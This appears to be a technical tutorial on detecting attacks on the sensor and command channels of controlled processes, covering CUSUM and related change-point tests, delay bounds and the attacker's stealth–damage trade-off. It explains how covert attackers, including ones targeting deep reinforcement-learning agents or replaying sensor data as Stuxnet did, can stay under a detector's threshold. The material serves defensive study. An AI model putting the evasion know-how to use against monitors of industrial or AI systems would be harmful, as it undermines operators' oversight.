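# Detecting attacks on observation and control channels over time, and the attacker's trade-off between stealth and damage

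## A controlled process and the two channels an attacker can reach

A control system keeps a process in the state its owner wants. Sensors measure the process, a controller (a program, an electronic device, or sometimes a trained neural network) chooses an action based on the measurements, and valves or motors carry it out. Chemical plants, power grids, and self-driving cars all work this way. In many such systems, the measurements and commands now travel over computer networks, and someone who breaks into the network can falsify either. Attack detection is the statistical problem of recognizing falsified data soon after an attack starts, with few false alarms.

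Sequential change-point detection is older than networked control. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, trace it to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, with efficient procedures following in the 1950s and 1960s. An attacker, unlike a production line, can choose how the process goes wrong and may know which test is running. A large disturbance can do almost any amount of harm, but as Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, point out, an operator who detects it can change the control policy or shut the system down. The attacker therefore has to give up some damage to stay unnoticed. How much depends on the process, the channel under attack and the information the controller still has.

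### The process

Much of the theory models the process as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the process is in some state s and receives an action a. It then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and a reward r(s, a) scores the step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The controller chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

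There are two common ways to add up the rewards. The discounted value of a policy, starting from state s₀, is

V(s₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E means the expected value and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less. The average reward is the mean reward per step over a very long run. It suits a plant that operates for years, where the first hour hardly matters.

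Once the policy is fixed, the states form an ordinary Markov chain, with transition probabilities P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, assume, as work in this area usually does, that under any fixed policy the chain cannot get stuck in one of several separate regions. The share of time it spends in each state then settles to a fixed number μ(s), wherever it began. These numbers satisfy

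μ(s′) = Σₛ μ(s) P_π(s′ | s),

and they make up the long-run state distribution. The average reward is the reward in each state, weighted by μ. An attack that changes how the process moves will usually change μ too, and with it the damage per step.

As an example, a machine produces one result per step, either good or bad. Its state is the latest result, and the reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Whatever the current state, the next result is good with probability 0.9 under the intended action and 0.5 under a substituted one. In normal operation, the machine therefore spends 90% of its time in the good state, and the average reward is 0.9. If an attacker substitutes the action at every step, the average falls to 0.5, so the damage is 0.4 per step. With γ = 0.95 and a start in the good state, the discounted value drops from 18.1 to 10.5.

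The machine is simpler than most real processes because its results are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The same calculations apply to a process with memory, but with probabilities conditional on its current state.

### The attacker's place in the loop

In each turn of the control loop, a sensor measures the process's state sₜ, and the observation channel carries the measurement to the controller. The controller uses its policy π to pick an action aₜ, which the control channel carries to the process. The process then moves to state sₜ₊₁, and the sensor measures again. An attacker on either channel follows an attack policy φ, a rule for replacing the measurements or actions that the channel carries. The controller under attack is called the victim.

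*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker on the observation channel who replaces the true state s with a false one, φ(s), usually from a limited set of states near s, such as those within a sensor's error. The victim chooses its action based on the false state, but the action reaches the process intact, and the process moves on from the true state. In their example, a car plans its route from satellite positioning, and an attacker shifts the reported position so that a route that looks safe on the map runs into a wall. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from models in which an opponent alters the physics, such as the mass of a robot's limb, or acts on the true state directly. Research on trained agents has concentrated on the observation channel, and the survey *Enhancing Security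 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists such attacks among the most extensively studied.

An attacker who controls only the observation channel can do harm only through the victim's policy. If the machine's controller sends the intended action regardless of the last result, false reports of good or bad results do no harm. They can do harm once the controller responds to them, for instance by stopping the machine after a run of bad results.

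The victim can no longer see the true states, but its log of commands is still accurate because the process received exactly those commands. The transition probabilities P have not changed either. The victim can therefore check whether the sequence of reported states is consistent with P, given the commands. An attacker who falsifies readings carelessly risks detection, because each false reading has to fit the readings before and after it. A second sensor with its own route to the controller would also help, provided the attacker has not reached it.

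On the control channel the position is reversed. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, consider an attacker who reads the state s and the command a, and delivers some other action ā to the process with probability φ(ā | s, a). The victim receives true measurements and remembers what it ordered, but has no view of what arrived. Its log of commands no longer describes what the process did receive. The states remain reliable evidence, and they now follow the altered probabilities

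P^φ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ā φ(ā | s, a) P(s′ | s, ā).

Any test for the attack has to work from the difference between P^φ and P.

In Russo and Proutiere's model, observing the reward doesn't help the victim detect an attack, because the victim computes the reward from the measured state and its own command, both of which it already has. The machine's drop from 90% to 50% good results is already visible in the states. In Santi and colleagues' model, the controller observes only the sequence of states and learns the average reward at the very end. They point out that if two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, but one has a lower reward, the attacker can swap them indefinitely without leaving a trace. For example, suppose the machine has a third action that also produces good results 90% of the time but uses twice the fuel. A fuel gauge would reveal the substitution,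 but no test on the results could.

An attacker may also have access to both channels. Zhou and Hu study a continuous-time process in which one attack signal alters the state and another biases the sensor. The controller assumes the system is secure and treats each corrupted reading as genuine, so its estimate of the state drifts from the one that someone aware of the attack would form. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who first eavesdrops to learn how the process behaves, then cuts the controller off from it. The attacker feeds the controller invented states from the learned model while steering the real process elsewhere. To detect the attack, the controller must rely on its earlier knowledge of the process and on errors in the attacker's model.

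Stuxnet, the malware built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, altered both commands and readings. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the code and from evidence about the plant. An early variant took over the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges' valves and pressure sensors. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop to the control room's screens and alarm routines, while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The plant's legitimate control program kept running on the false inputs, but its commands had no effect. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, describes the same recording as 21 snapshots taken one second apart. It also reports that the code first waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days. Langner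 found that a later variant, which changed the speed of the rotors, did not use the replay, although many accounts say it did. Neither analysis establishes how much damage the valve attack did. Langner infers that the attackers held back on purpose, because the code monitored the pressure closely. Letting it rise unchecked could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and exposed the operation.

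### Weighing the evidence

Suppose the victim knows the statistics of its data both in normal operation and under attack. The second half of that is a strong assumption, but it gives the cleanest starting point. For an observation x, write p₀(x) for its probability in normal operation and p₁(x) for its probability under attack. The log-likelihood ratio is

z(x) = ln [ p₁(x) / p₀(x) ].

For a control-channel attack on an MDP, each observed move from s to s′ after command a contributes z = ln [ P^φ(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ] to the log-likelihood ratio. A positive value favours attack and a negative one favours normal operation. Russo and Proutiere show that the victim's policy cancels out of the ratio, because the victim chooses commands by the same rule with or without the attack.

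For the machine there are only two values:

- a good result gives ln(0.5 / 0.9) = −0.588;
- a bad result gives ln(0.5 / 0.1) = +1.609.

A bad result is therefore much stronger evidence than a good one, because bad results are rare in normal operation. The ratios for successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add. For the results bad, good, bad, the logarithms sum to 2.63, and e^2.63 is about 14, so that record is about 14 times as probable under attack as in normal operation. This is some evidence of an attack, but a machine that runs all day will produce such records by chance quite often.

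How fast does evidence build up on average? The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected log-likelihood ratio when the data come from the first of two distributions:

KL(p₁, p₀) = Σₓ p₁(x) ln [ p₁(x) / p₀(x) ].

It is zero only if the distributions are the same. With the attack running, the machine gives good and bad results equally often, so

KL = 0.5 × (−0.588) + 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.511.

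The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Santi and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give 0.737 bits for the same quantity. In normal operation the expected log-likelihood ratio is 0.9 × (−0.588) + 0.1 × 1.609 = −0.368. The running total therefore tends to fall during normal operation and rise once the attack begins. The two rates differ because the KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped.

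In a process with memory the divergence differs from state to state, and what matters is its long-run average per step, the information rate

I = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) KL( P^φ(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) ),

where μ is the long-run state distribution under attack. For the machine every state has the same divergence, so I = 0.511. A stealthy attacker wants this number small. There is also an extreme to avoid: if the attack can produce a transition that is impossible in normal operation, its log-likelihood ratio is infinite, and one such observation settles the matter.

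### Raising an alarm or waiting

The victim does not know whether or when the attack will begin. As Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe it, the victim must decide after each new observation whether to let the process continue or stop it to raise an alarm. A detection rule specifies how to make that decision from the data so far. Mathematicians call the alarm time T a stopping time, which means that whether the alarm has sounded by step n depends only on the first n observations.

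Let ν be the change point, the first step under attack. An alarm before ν is false. The detection delay is the number of steps from ν to the alarm. A good detection rule keeps this delay short and keeps M, the mean time to false alarm in normal operation, long. Both are counted in steps, so their length in real time depends on how often the process is sampled. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a 60-sample delay, which is two months for a process sampled daily and one second for one sampled 60 times a second.

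The simplest rule for the machine is to raise an alarm after some number of bad results in a row. The two averages are then easy to compute if we count from the first attacked result and assume that the result just before it was good.

| Bad results in a row before an alarm | Mean time to false alarm, M | Mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | 2 steps |
| 2 | 110 steps | 6 steps |
| 3 | 1,110 steps | 14 steps |

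An operator who can tolerate a false alarm every ten steps detects the attack almost at once. If the operator wants more than a thousand steps between false alarms, detection takes fourteen steps on average. At a damage of 0.4 per step, the process loses 5.6 good results in that time.

Which row to choose depends on what is at stake and on what one assumes about ν. If the victim can put probabilities on when a change will come, it can weigh false alarms against delay and minimise the expected loss. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) treats this version as a decision process with a hidden state (changed or not) and two actions, "continue" and "stop and announce change". This works well for wear in a bearing, but an attacker picks the starting time, so the victim has little basis for assigning probabilities to it. Russo and Proutiere therefore judge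 a rule by its worst expected delay over all change points and all histories before the change, subject to a minimum for M.

Counting bad results in a row also discards evidence. The record bad, bad, good, bad, bad is about 347 times as probable under attack as in normal operation, yet the three-in-a-row rule raises no alarm, because one good result resets the count to zero. Page's CUSUM test, published in 1954, instead keeps a running sum of log-likelihood ratios, so a good result lowers the sum by only 0.588.

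## Page's CUSUM test, step by step

*Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), by E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, is about detecting a drop in a production line's quality that may come at any time. Page judged an inspection scheme by its average run length, the mean number of items inspected before someone acts. This is the mean time to false alarm, M, while the output is good, and the detection delay once it is bad, when a longer delay means more scrap.

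### Wald's test and why it needs restarting

Page's test builds on the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test decides which of two distributions produced a set of data, assuming that one of them produced all of it. After each observation, the tester adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running sum. The tester accepts one distribution if the sum reaches an upper limit, accepts the other if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). For the machine, with a 1% chance of each mistake, Wald's formulas give limits of about +4.6 (attack) and −4.6 (normal operation). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, whichever distribution is true.

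An inspector has a different problem, because the distribution can change partway through. Suppose the machine runs normally for 1,000 steps before the attack begins. With no lower limit, the sum falls by 0.368 per step and is near −368 when the attack starts. It then rises by 0.511 per step, so it takes about 720 attacked steps to return to zero. With a lower limit, the test correctly concludes within the first few dozen steps that the machine is normal and stops, so it is no longer running if an attack begins the following day.

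Page's method starts a new test whenever the previous one ends in favour of normal operation. The lower limit is zero, so a test ends this way as soon as its evidence no longer favours an attack. The upper limit is the alarm threshold h.

### The recursion

Write zₙ for the log-likelihood ratio of the n-th observation and Wₙ for the CUSUM statistic after it. Then

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + zₙ), with W₀ = 0,

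and the victim raises an alarm the first time Wₙ reaches h. Each step takes one addition and two comparisons, and the victim has to store only one number.

That number is also the answer to a question about the whole record. For any possible change point k, the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from step k to step n measures how much better the data fit an attack that began at k than no attack. The CUSUM statistic is the largest of these sums:

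Wₙ = max over k from 1 to n + 1 of (z_k + z_{k+1} + … + zₙ).

The choice k = n + 1 means that no attack has started yet, and its sum is zero.

The two formulas agree because zₙ adds the same amount to the sum for every earlier candidate, so the candidate with the largest sum stays the same. The only new candidate is "no attack yet", whose sum is zero. It becomes the largest exactly when the previous largest sum falls below zero, which is when the statistic resets. The reset discards nothing useful, because if the sum since step k is negative, a later starting point will fit the data better than k does, whatever the next observations are.

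*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* gives another way to compute the same statistic, which is to keep Wald's sum without resetting it and subtract its lowest value so far. In the example with 1,000 normal steps, the victim would measure only the climb from −368.

### A trace on the machine

This example uses h = 6.9 and has six steps of normal operation, then nine in which the attacker always substitutes the action. A bad result adds 1.609 to the CUSUM statistic and a good one subtracts 0.588.

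| Step | Result | Old value plus z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | good | −0.59 | 0 |
| Normal 2 | good | −0.59 | 0 |
| Normal 3 | bad | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Normal 4 | good | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Normal 5 | good | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Normal 6 | good | −0.15 | 0 |
| Attack 1 | bad | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Attack 2 | good | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Attack 3 | bad | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Attack 4 | bad | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Attack 5 | good | 3.65 | 3.65 |
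| Attack 6 | bad | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Attack 7 | good | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Attack 8 | bad | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| Attack 9 | bad | 7.89 | 7.89 (alarm) |

The bad result at the third normal step happens by chance, and three good results are enough to cancel it. Good results still occur during the attack, but not often enough to bring the sum back to zero, and the alarm sounds at the ninth attacked step. A rule that requires three bad results in a row would not have raised an alarm, since this record never has more than two in a row.

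The statistic also gives an estimate of when the attack began. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, uses the step after the statistic's last zero, which here is the first attacked step. If that step had given a good result, the estimate would have been one step late. An operator deciding which output to throw away will want this estimate as well as the alarm.

At the alarm, the record since the last zero is about 2,680 times as probable under attack as in normal operation (e^7.89). This ratio overstates the evidence for an attack, because at every step the test uses the starting point that makes the ratio largest. The threshold has to be set high enough to allow for that.

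### What the threshold controls

A lower threshold leads to earlier alarms but also more false ones. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a CUSUM test with a threshold of 2 took 60 samples to detect a shift in the mean of a tenth of a standard deviation, which occurred at sample 500. With a threshold of 1, the test would have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

Halme and Koivunen (2026) note in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that M is at least e^h. A victim who wants at least 1,000 steps between false alarms can therefore set h = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 without knowing anything more about the process.

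The guarantee holds because the likelihood ratio of one observation averages 1 in normal operation. For the machine, the average is 0.9 × (0.5 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.5 / 0.1) = 1. A running product of independent ratios also averages 1, and no rule for when to stop can raise that average. The chance that the product ever reaches e^h is therefore at most e^−h, since otherwise stopping at that point would give an average above 1.

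This bounds the chance of a false alarm in a single test that starts at a fixed step and has no lower limit. CUSUM amounts to starting such a test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of them reaches h. Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount a 1971 theorem by Gary Lorden, which states that if each test has at most a chance α of ever raising a false alarm, the mean wait for the first false alarm from any of them is at least 1/α. With α = e^−h, the mean wait for a false alarm from CUSUM is therefore at least e^h steps.

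For the machine, one can calculate M and the mean delay directly by following the sum from zero until it reaches h or returns to zero. The delays below assume that the sum is zero when the attack begins.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed M (e^h) | Actual M | Mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10 steps | 61 steps | 4.6 steps |
| 4.6 | 99 steps | 560 steps | 8.7 steps |
| 6.9 | 992 steps | 7,350 steps | 13.7 steps |

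The guarantee is very cautious. At h = 6.9, only about one attempt in 4,950 gets from zero to the threshold in normal operation, and an attempt lasts 1.49 steps on average, so the average time between false alarms is about 7,350 steps. Part of the gap exists because the sum jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, so a false alarm takes more evidence than h. Tests that start at neighbouring steps also share most of their data, so their false alarms tend to cluster.

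The delay is easier to predict. Under attack the sum rises by I = 0.511 per step on average, so it should take about h / I = 13.5 steps to reach 6.9, close to the actual 13.7. Raising h by 2.3 adds four or five steps to the victim's delay and multiplies M by roughly ten. This is a good trade-off, and a better one than counting bad results in a row, since the three-in-a-row rule has nearly the same delay but raises false alarms more than six times as often.

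For most processes, no simple formula gives the exact M. Halme and Koivunen suggest simulating normal operation and adjusting h until the simulated M matches the target. With data like the machine's, the victim cannot match every target exactly, because the sum can take only certain values, so a small change in h may have no effect.

### Target value and allowance

Quality engineers usually write CUSUM in terms of the measurement itself. They choose a target value μ₀, which is the mean in normal operation, and an allowance k. For a measurement xₙ, the statistic that looks for an upward shift is

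Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − μ₀) − k).

Deviations from target average zero in normal operation, but without the allowance k, their sum would wander further from zero over time. Subtracting k at each step makes the sum drift down unless the mean has risen by more than k.

This is the same test in different units. If the measurements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the attack raises the mean by δ, the log-likelihood ratio is

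z = (δ / σ²) (x − μ₀ − δ/2).

The best allowance for a shift of δ is therefore half of it, k = δ/2. Bourazas's table gives a threshold of 5.07σ for a shift of one standard deviation (so k = 0.5σ) and an M of 1,000. The two versions have the same units in this case, and the e^h guarantee would require a threshold of 6.91. Evidence accumulates at 0.5 nats per observation, so relying on the guarantee would add about 3.7 observations of delay. That may matter if the attacker does a lot of damage in each one.

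The machine has an allowance too. If we divide both of its log-likelihood ratios by their difference, 2.197, a bad result adds 1 − 0.2675, a good one subtracts 0.2675, and the threshold of 6.9 becomes 3.14. The allowance, 0.2675, is the proportion of bad results above which the sum rises on average. Normal operation produces 10% bad results and full substitution produces 50%. An attacker who substitutes the action on a random 40% of steps produces 26%, so the sum still tends to fall. The alarm will come eventually, as it does in normal operation, but not quickly. A victim who expects weaker attacks needs a smaller allowance, and therefore a higher threshold to keep the same M. The recursion also works with scores other than log-likelihood ratios, as long as they fall on average in normal operation and rise under attack.

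A sensor reading can be wrong in either direction, so operators often run two of these sums, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts. Their false alarm rates add, so 1/M = 1/M_up + 1/M_down. For an overall M of 200, each sum must have an M of 400, which for k = 0.5σ means raising both thresholds from 3.50σ to 4.17σ.

All these figures assume independent measurements, but measurements of a controlled process are seldom independent. Bourazas gives an example with a nominal M of 200. The actual M is 38 if half of each deviation from target carries over to the next reading, and 743 if half carries over with the opposite sign. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. For a Markov decision process, the log-likelihood ratio already accounts for the current state and command, so the victim needs no separate correction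 if its model of the process is right.

### Other charts and the shifts they suit

CUSUM has several rivals, and the main difference between them is how they use past data.

The oldest is Walter Shewhart's control chart, from the 1920s. It compares only the latest observation, or the latest batch, with fixed limits, typically three standard deviations on either side of the target. It works best when a shift is large enough to show up at once. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* cites a proof that no other test with the same false alarm rate is more likely to catch a known change at the step where it occurs. On the machine, the chart would have to raise an alarm at every bad result or not at all, unless the victim grouped results into batches.

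To show where the Shewhart chart fails, Bourazas simulates ten samples of five measurements each, then ten more after the mean has risen by 0.2 standard deviations. The Shewhart chart misses the shift, while a CUSUM chart with k = 0.25 detects it at the third shifted sample. That run was lucky, because the standardised sample means after the shift averaged 1.38, when their expected value was 0.45. David Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas also gives, puts the mean delay for this CUSUM chart at about 22 samples.

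A fairer comparison gives both charts the same M, say 370, and uses both to detect only upward shifts. For the same small shift, the CUSUM chart then takes about 28 samples on average and the Shewhart chart about 100. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is faster, taking about 1.7 samples on average while the CUSUM chart takes about three. A larger allowance would narrow that gap but make the CUSUM chart slower to detect small shifts. Many operators run both charts together.

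The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart uses all past data, with weights that shrink with age. Its statistic is

Eₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Eₙ₋₁,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, a reading from ten steps ago counts about a tenth as much as the newest one. CUSUM instead gives full weight to everything since its last zero and no weight to anything earlier, so the data themselves decide how far back it looks. A small λ suits small, lasting shifts, much as a small allowance does. A larger λ suits larger shifts, and λ = 1 gives the Shewhart chart. The average can also sink below the target by chance, in which case it has to climb back before it can reveal an upward shift. CUSUM cannot build up a deficit of this kind because it stops at zero.

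The Shiryaev–Roberts test is the closest relative of CUSUM. It uses the same likelihood ratios but adds up the evidence for every possible starting point, where CUSUM keeps only the best one. Its statistic follows

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) e^{zₙ}, with R₀ = 0,

and the alarm sounds when Rₙ reaches a threshold A. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) compares R to a bank account that receives one dollar per step and earns interest or loses money according to the data. In normal operation the average interest is zero, so the balance after n deposits averages n dollars. This also gives a quick proof that M is at least A: the balance at the alarm is at least A dollars, so on average it must have taken at least A deposits to get there.

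The Shiryaev–Roberts test has no reset. After the six normal steps in the trace, W is back at zero, but R is 2.63 because it still includes some evidence from the accidental bad result, which can help if an attack follows. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation, with both tests' thresholds set to give an M of 1,000. CUSUM had the smaller worst-case delay, which occurs when the change comes at the start of monitoring. For later changes, Shiryaev–Roberts was faster on average.

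The choice between these two tests therefore depends less on the size of the shift than on its timing. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report a proof that Shiryaev–Roberts, restarted after each false alarm, has the shortest average delay for a change that comes after a long period of monitoring. They recommend this setting for detecting intrusions into computer networks, where false alarms do little harm and attacks are rare. The proof assumes that the starting time does not depend on the data. But an attacker who reads the same states and commands as the victim can compute W and wait for it to hit zero before starting. The worst-case delay matters against such an attacker, and no test with the same M has a shorter one than CUSUM when the observations are independent and the victim knows both distributions.

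## The shortest possible detection delay

Whether any test can beat CUSUM depends on how we measure delay, because a test's delay varies with when the attack begins. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that no test with a given M has the smallest mean delay for every possible change point. For example, a victim could always make a test more sensitive around step 500, and it would beat the others if the attack started there.

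### Scoring a test when the starting time is unknown

Albert Shiryaev's answer, from the 1960s, was to put probabilities on the change point. In the version that Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, present, the change comes at each step with the same small probability ρ, provided it has not come already. The victim can then calculate p, the probability that the change has already happened. At each step p first rises to p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ, because the change may be happening right now. Bayes' rule then takes in the new observation, whose likelihood ratio is L = e^z:

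p_new = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃).

For the machine with ρ = 0.01, three bad results at the very start take p from 0 to 0.05, 0.23 and 0.61. Shiryaev proved that the best test raises an alarm when p reaches a fixed level. It has the smallest average delay of all tests with the same probability α of a false alarm. For small α, that delay is roughly

|ln α| / ( KL(p₁, p₀) + |ln(1 − ρ)| ).

The second term in the denominator is what the prior contributes at each step. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of one standard deviation with ρ = 0.01. Cutting the probability of a false alarm from 0.56% to 0.056% lengthened the mean delay from 13.9 to 18.6 observations, an increase of 4.7, close to the 4.5 that the formula predicts. If the prior is strong and the data are weak, the victim can nearly ignore the data and raise the alarm at a time fixed in advance.

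An attacker follows no such schedule. Without a prior, the probability of a false alarm is undefined, so the theory uses M instead.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, opened the way to a theory without priors. Lorden's worst-case delay is

D_L = max over ν and x₁ … x_{ν−1} of E_ν[ T − ν + 1 | x₁ … x_{ν−1}, T ≥ ν ].

Here T is the alarm time, E_ν is the expected value when the attack begins at step ν, and an alarm at the first attacked step counts as a delay of 1. The maximum covers every starting time and every record the victim could have seen by then, except records of probability zero.

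Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion in 1985, which keeps the worst starting time but averages over the records before it:

D_P = max over ν of E_ν[ T − ν + 1 | T ≥ ν ].

D_P never exceeds D_L. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the two are equal for CUSUM because an attack at the first step, when the statistic is zero, already causes the worst-case delay.

The two criteria give different delays for a rule that raises an alarm after two bad results in a row. Once an attack begins, this rule takes 6 steps on average if the last normal result was good, but only 4 if it was bad, because the count is already at one. If the victim starts the count at one with probability 9.2% and at zero otherwise, these probabilities stay the same from step to step while no alarm is raised, because they match those of the count after a long alarm-free run. The average delay is then 5.8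 steps under Pollak's criterion, whenever the attack begins, and still 6 under Lorden's. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* derives an almost optimal test for the milder criterion. The test is the Shiryaev–Roberts test with a random starting value, chosen in the same way so that the mean delay does not depend on the change point.

The choice between Pollak's and Lorden's measures of delay depends on what the attacker can see. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives both from a single model of the change time. Pollak's delay is the worst case over unknown probabilities for the change time that do not depend on the data, and Lorden's is the worst case when those probabilities may depend on everything observed so far. Pollak's measure therefore suits an attacker who chooses the start time without seeing the data, while Lorden's suits one who reads the channel,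 as in Russo and Proutiere's model.

Lorden's criterion assumes that a change begins when past observations make it hardest to detect. This is too pessimistic for a wearing bearing, because the onset of wear doesn't depend on those observations, but it is accurate for an attacker who reads the channel and can choose when to start. If the attacker can start only at certain times, such as when a technician connects a laptop, a victim who knows those times may be able to do better than CUSUM.

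### The log M law

Lorden's main result concerns the smallest D_L that any test can achieve when its mean time to false alarm is at least M. As M grows,

smallest D_L ~ ln M / KL(p₁, p₀),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. This explains why a tenfold increase in M costs the machine's victim only four or five steps of delay: ln 10 / 0.511 = 4.5. If an attack shifts the mean of a normal distribution by δ standard deviations, the KL divergence is δ²/2, so halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long.

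The proof has two halves. One shows that CUSUM does this well, and the other that nothing does better.

For the first half, the mean time to false alarm is at least e^h, so choosing h = ln M makes it at least M. For the delay, CUSUM amounts to starting a new test at every step, so its alarm comes no later than that of the test that starts when the attack does. The sum in that test rises by KL(p₁, p₀) per step on average, so the average number of steps to reach h is the sum of h and the average overshoot, divided by KL(p₁, p₀). On the machine the overshoot is less than 1.61, so the average delay at h = 6.9 is at most 16.7 steps. The overshoot matters less as h grows.

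The delay is thus linear in the threshold h. M is exponential in h, because before the change the sum has to climb to h against its drift. The delay therefore grows as the logarithm of M.

Both relations are exact when the victim watches a signal continuously and the noise is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. If the attack adds a steady drift μ, the information rate is I = μ²/2, and the formulas that Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use are

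M = (e^h − h − 1) / I and delay = (h − 1 + e^−h) / I.

With μ = 1 and M = 10,000, the threshold is 8.52 and the delay is 15.0 units of time. The law's estimate, ln M / I, is 18.4.

The second half is harder because it has to cover every possible test. Any results that set off an alarm during an attack can also occur by chance in normal operation. Suppose that some test for the machine catches the attack within ten steps at least half the time, whatever came before. The ten-step records that set off its alarm must then have a total probability of at least 0.5 under attack. To keep false alarms rare, the test should react to the records most typical of an attack, which are all those with six or more bad results and half of those with exactly five. In normal operation, these records still have a total probability of 0.00089. Every block of ten steps therefore has at least that chance of a false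 alarm, so M cannot exceed 10 / 0.00089, or about 11,200 steps.

The same calculation for 20 steps limits M to about 5.1 million. In general, the log-likelihood ratio of m attacked steps is close to m × KL(p₁, p₀), so the records that raise the alarm are about e^(m × KL(p₁, p₀)) times rarer in normal operation than under attack. Apart from factors that grow much more slowly, M is at most e^(m × KL(p₁, p₀)), so m must be at least ln M / KL(p₁, p₀).

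Lorden's law does not rule out another test beating CUSUM by a few steps at a particular M. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) does. It proves that, for independent observations with known distributions, CUSUM has the smallest D_L of any test at every M, provided the victim sets the threshold so that CUSUM's mean time to false alarm is exactly M. On the machine, no test with an M of 7,350 or more has a worst-case mean delay below 13.7 steps. The victim can lower this limit only by getting better data or tolerating more false alarms, not by using a better algorithm.

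The exact optimum under Pollak's criterion took much longer to find. CUSUM also satisfies the log M law under this criterion, and the delay of Pollak's own test exceeds the optimum by an amount that shrinks to zero as M grows. But exact answers at a finite M existed only for special cases until *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) solved the general problem for independent data. Tajer describes a test by the probability that it is still running after each possible record. M is the sum of the average values of these probabilities. For a given change point, requiring the mean delay to be at most r gives a linear inequality in the same probabilities. Finding the largest possible M for a fixed r is therefore a linear programme with infinitely many variables. The shortest possible delay for a required M is the smallest r for which the largest possible M reaches the required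 value.

Near-optimal tests found in this way use a statistic similar to the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, but the amount added at each step and the alarm threshold may both change over time. In one example with two possible results per step, the optimal test is strictly better than any Shiryaev–Roberts test with a fixed starting value and a constant threshold. This matters mainly to a victim whose attacker cannot read the data.

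### Processes with memory

The next state of a controlled process usually depends on the current one, so its data are not independent. Tze Leung Lai extended the law to such data in 1998. The log-likelihood ratio of each observation now compares its probability under attack with its probability in normal operation, given everything observed before it:

zₙ = ln [ p₁(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) / p₀(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ].

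Lai's central condition is that, once the attack has begun, the average of these ratios settles to a positive number I. Lai also requires early bursts of evidence to be rare enough, since otherwise some test could beat the bound, and long stretches of evidence below I to be rare enough, since otherwise CUSUM would be slow. The smallest possible delay then grows as ln M / I under both Lorden's and Pollak's criteria, and CUSUM with h = ln M achieves this growth.

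For an attack on the control channel of a Markov decision process, I is the information rate. To show this, we can group the attacked steps by state s, command a and next state s′. All steps in a group have the same log-likelihood ratio, so the average ratio over n steps is the sum, over all groups, of the group's ratio times the fraction of steps in that group.

If the attacked chain is ergodic, the fraction of time it spends in state s converges to the same value, μ(s), wherever it starts. The victim issues command a on a fraction π(a | s) of the visits to s, and the process then moves to s′ with probability P^φ(s′ | s, a). Averaging the log-likelihood ratios over s′ gives the KL divergence for state s and command a, and averaging these divergences with weights μ(s)π(a | s) gives I.

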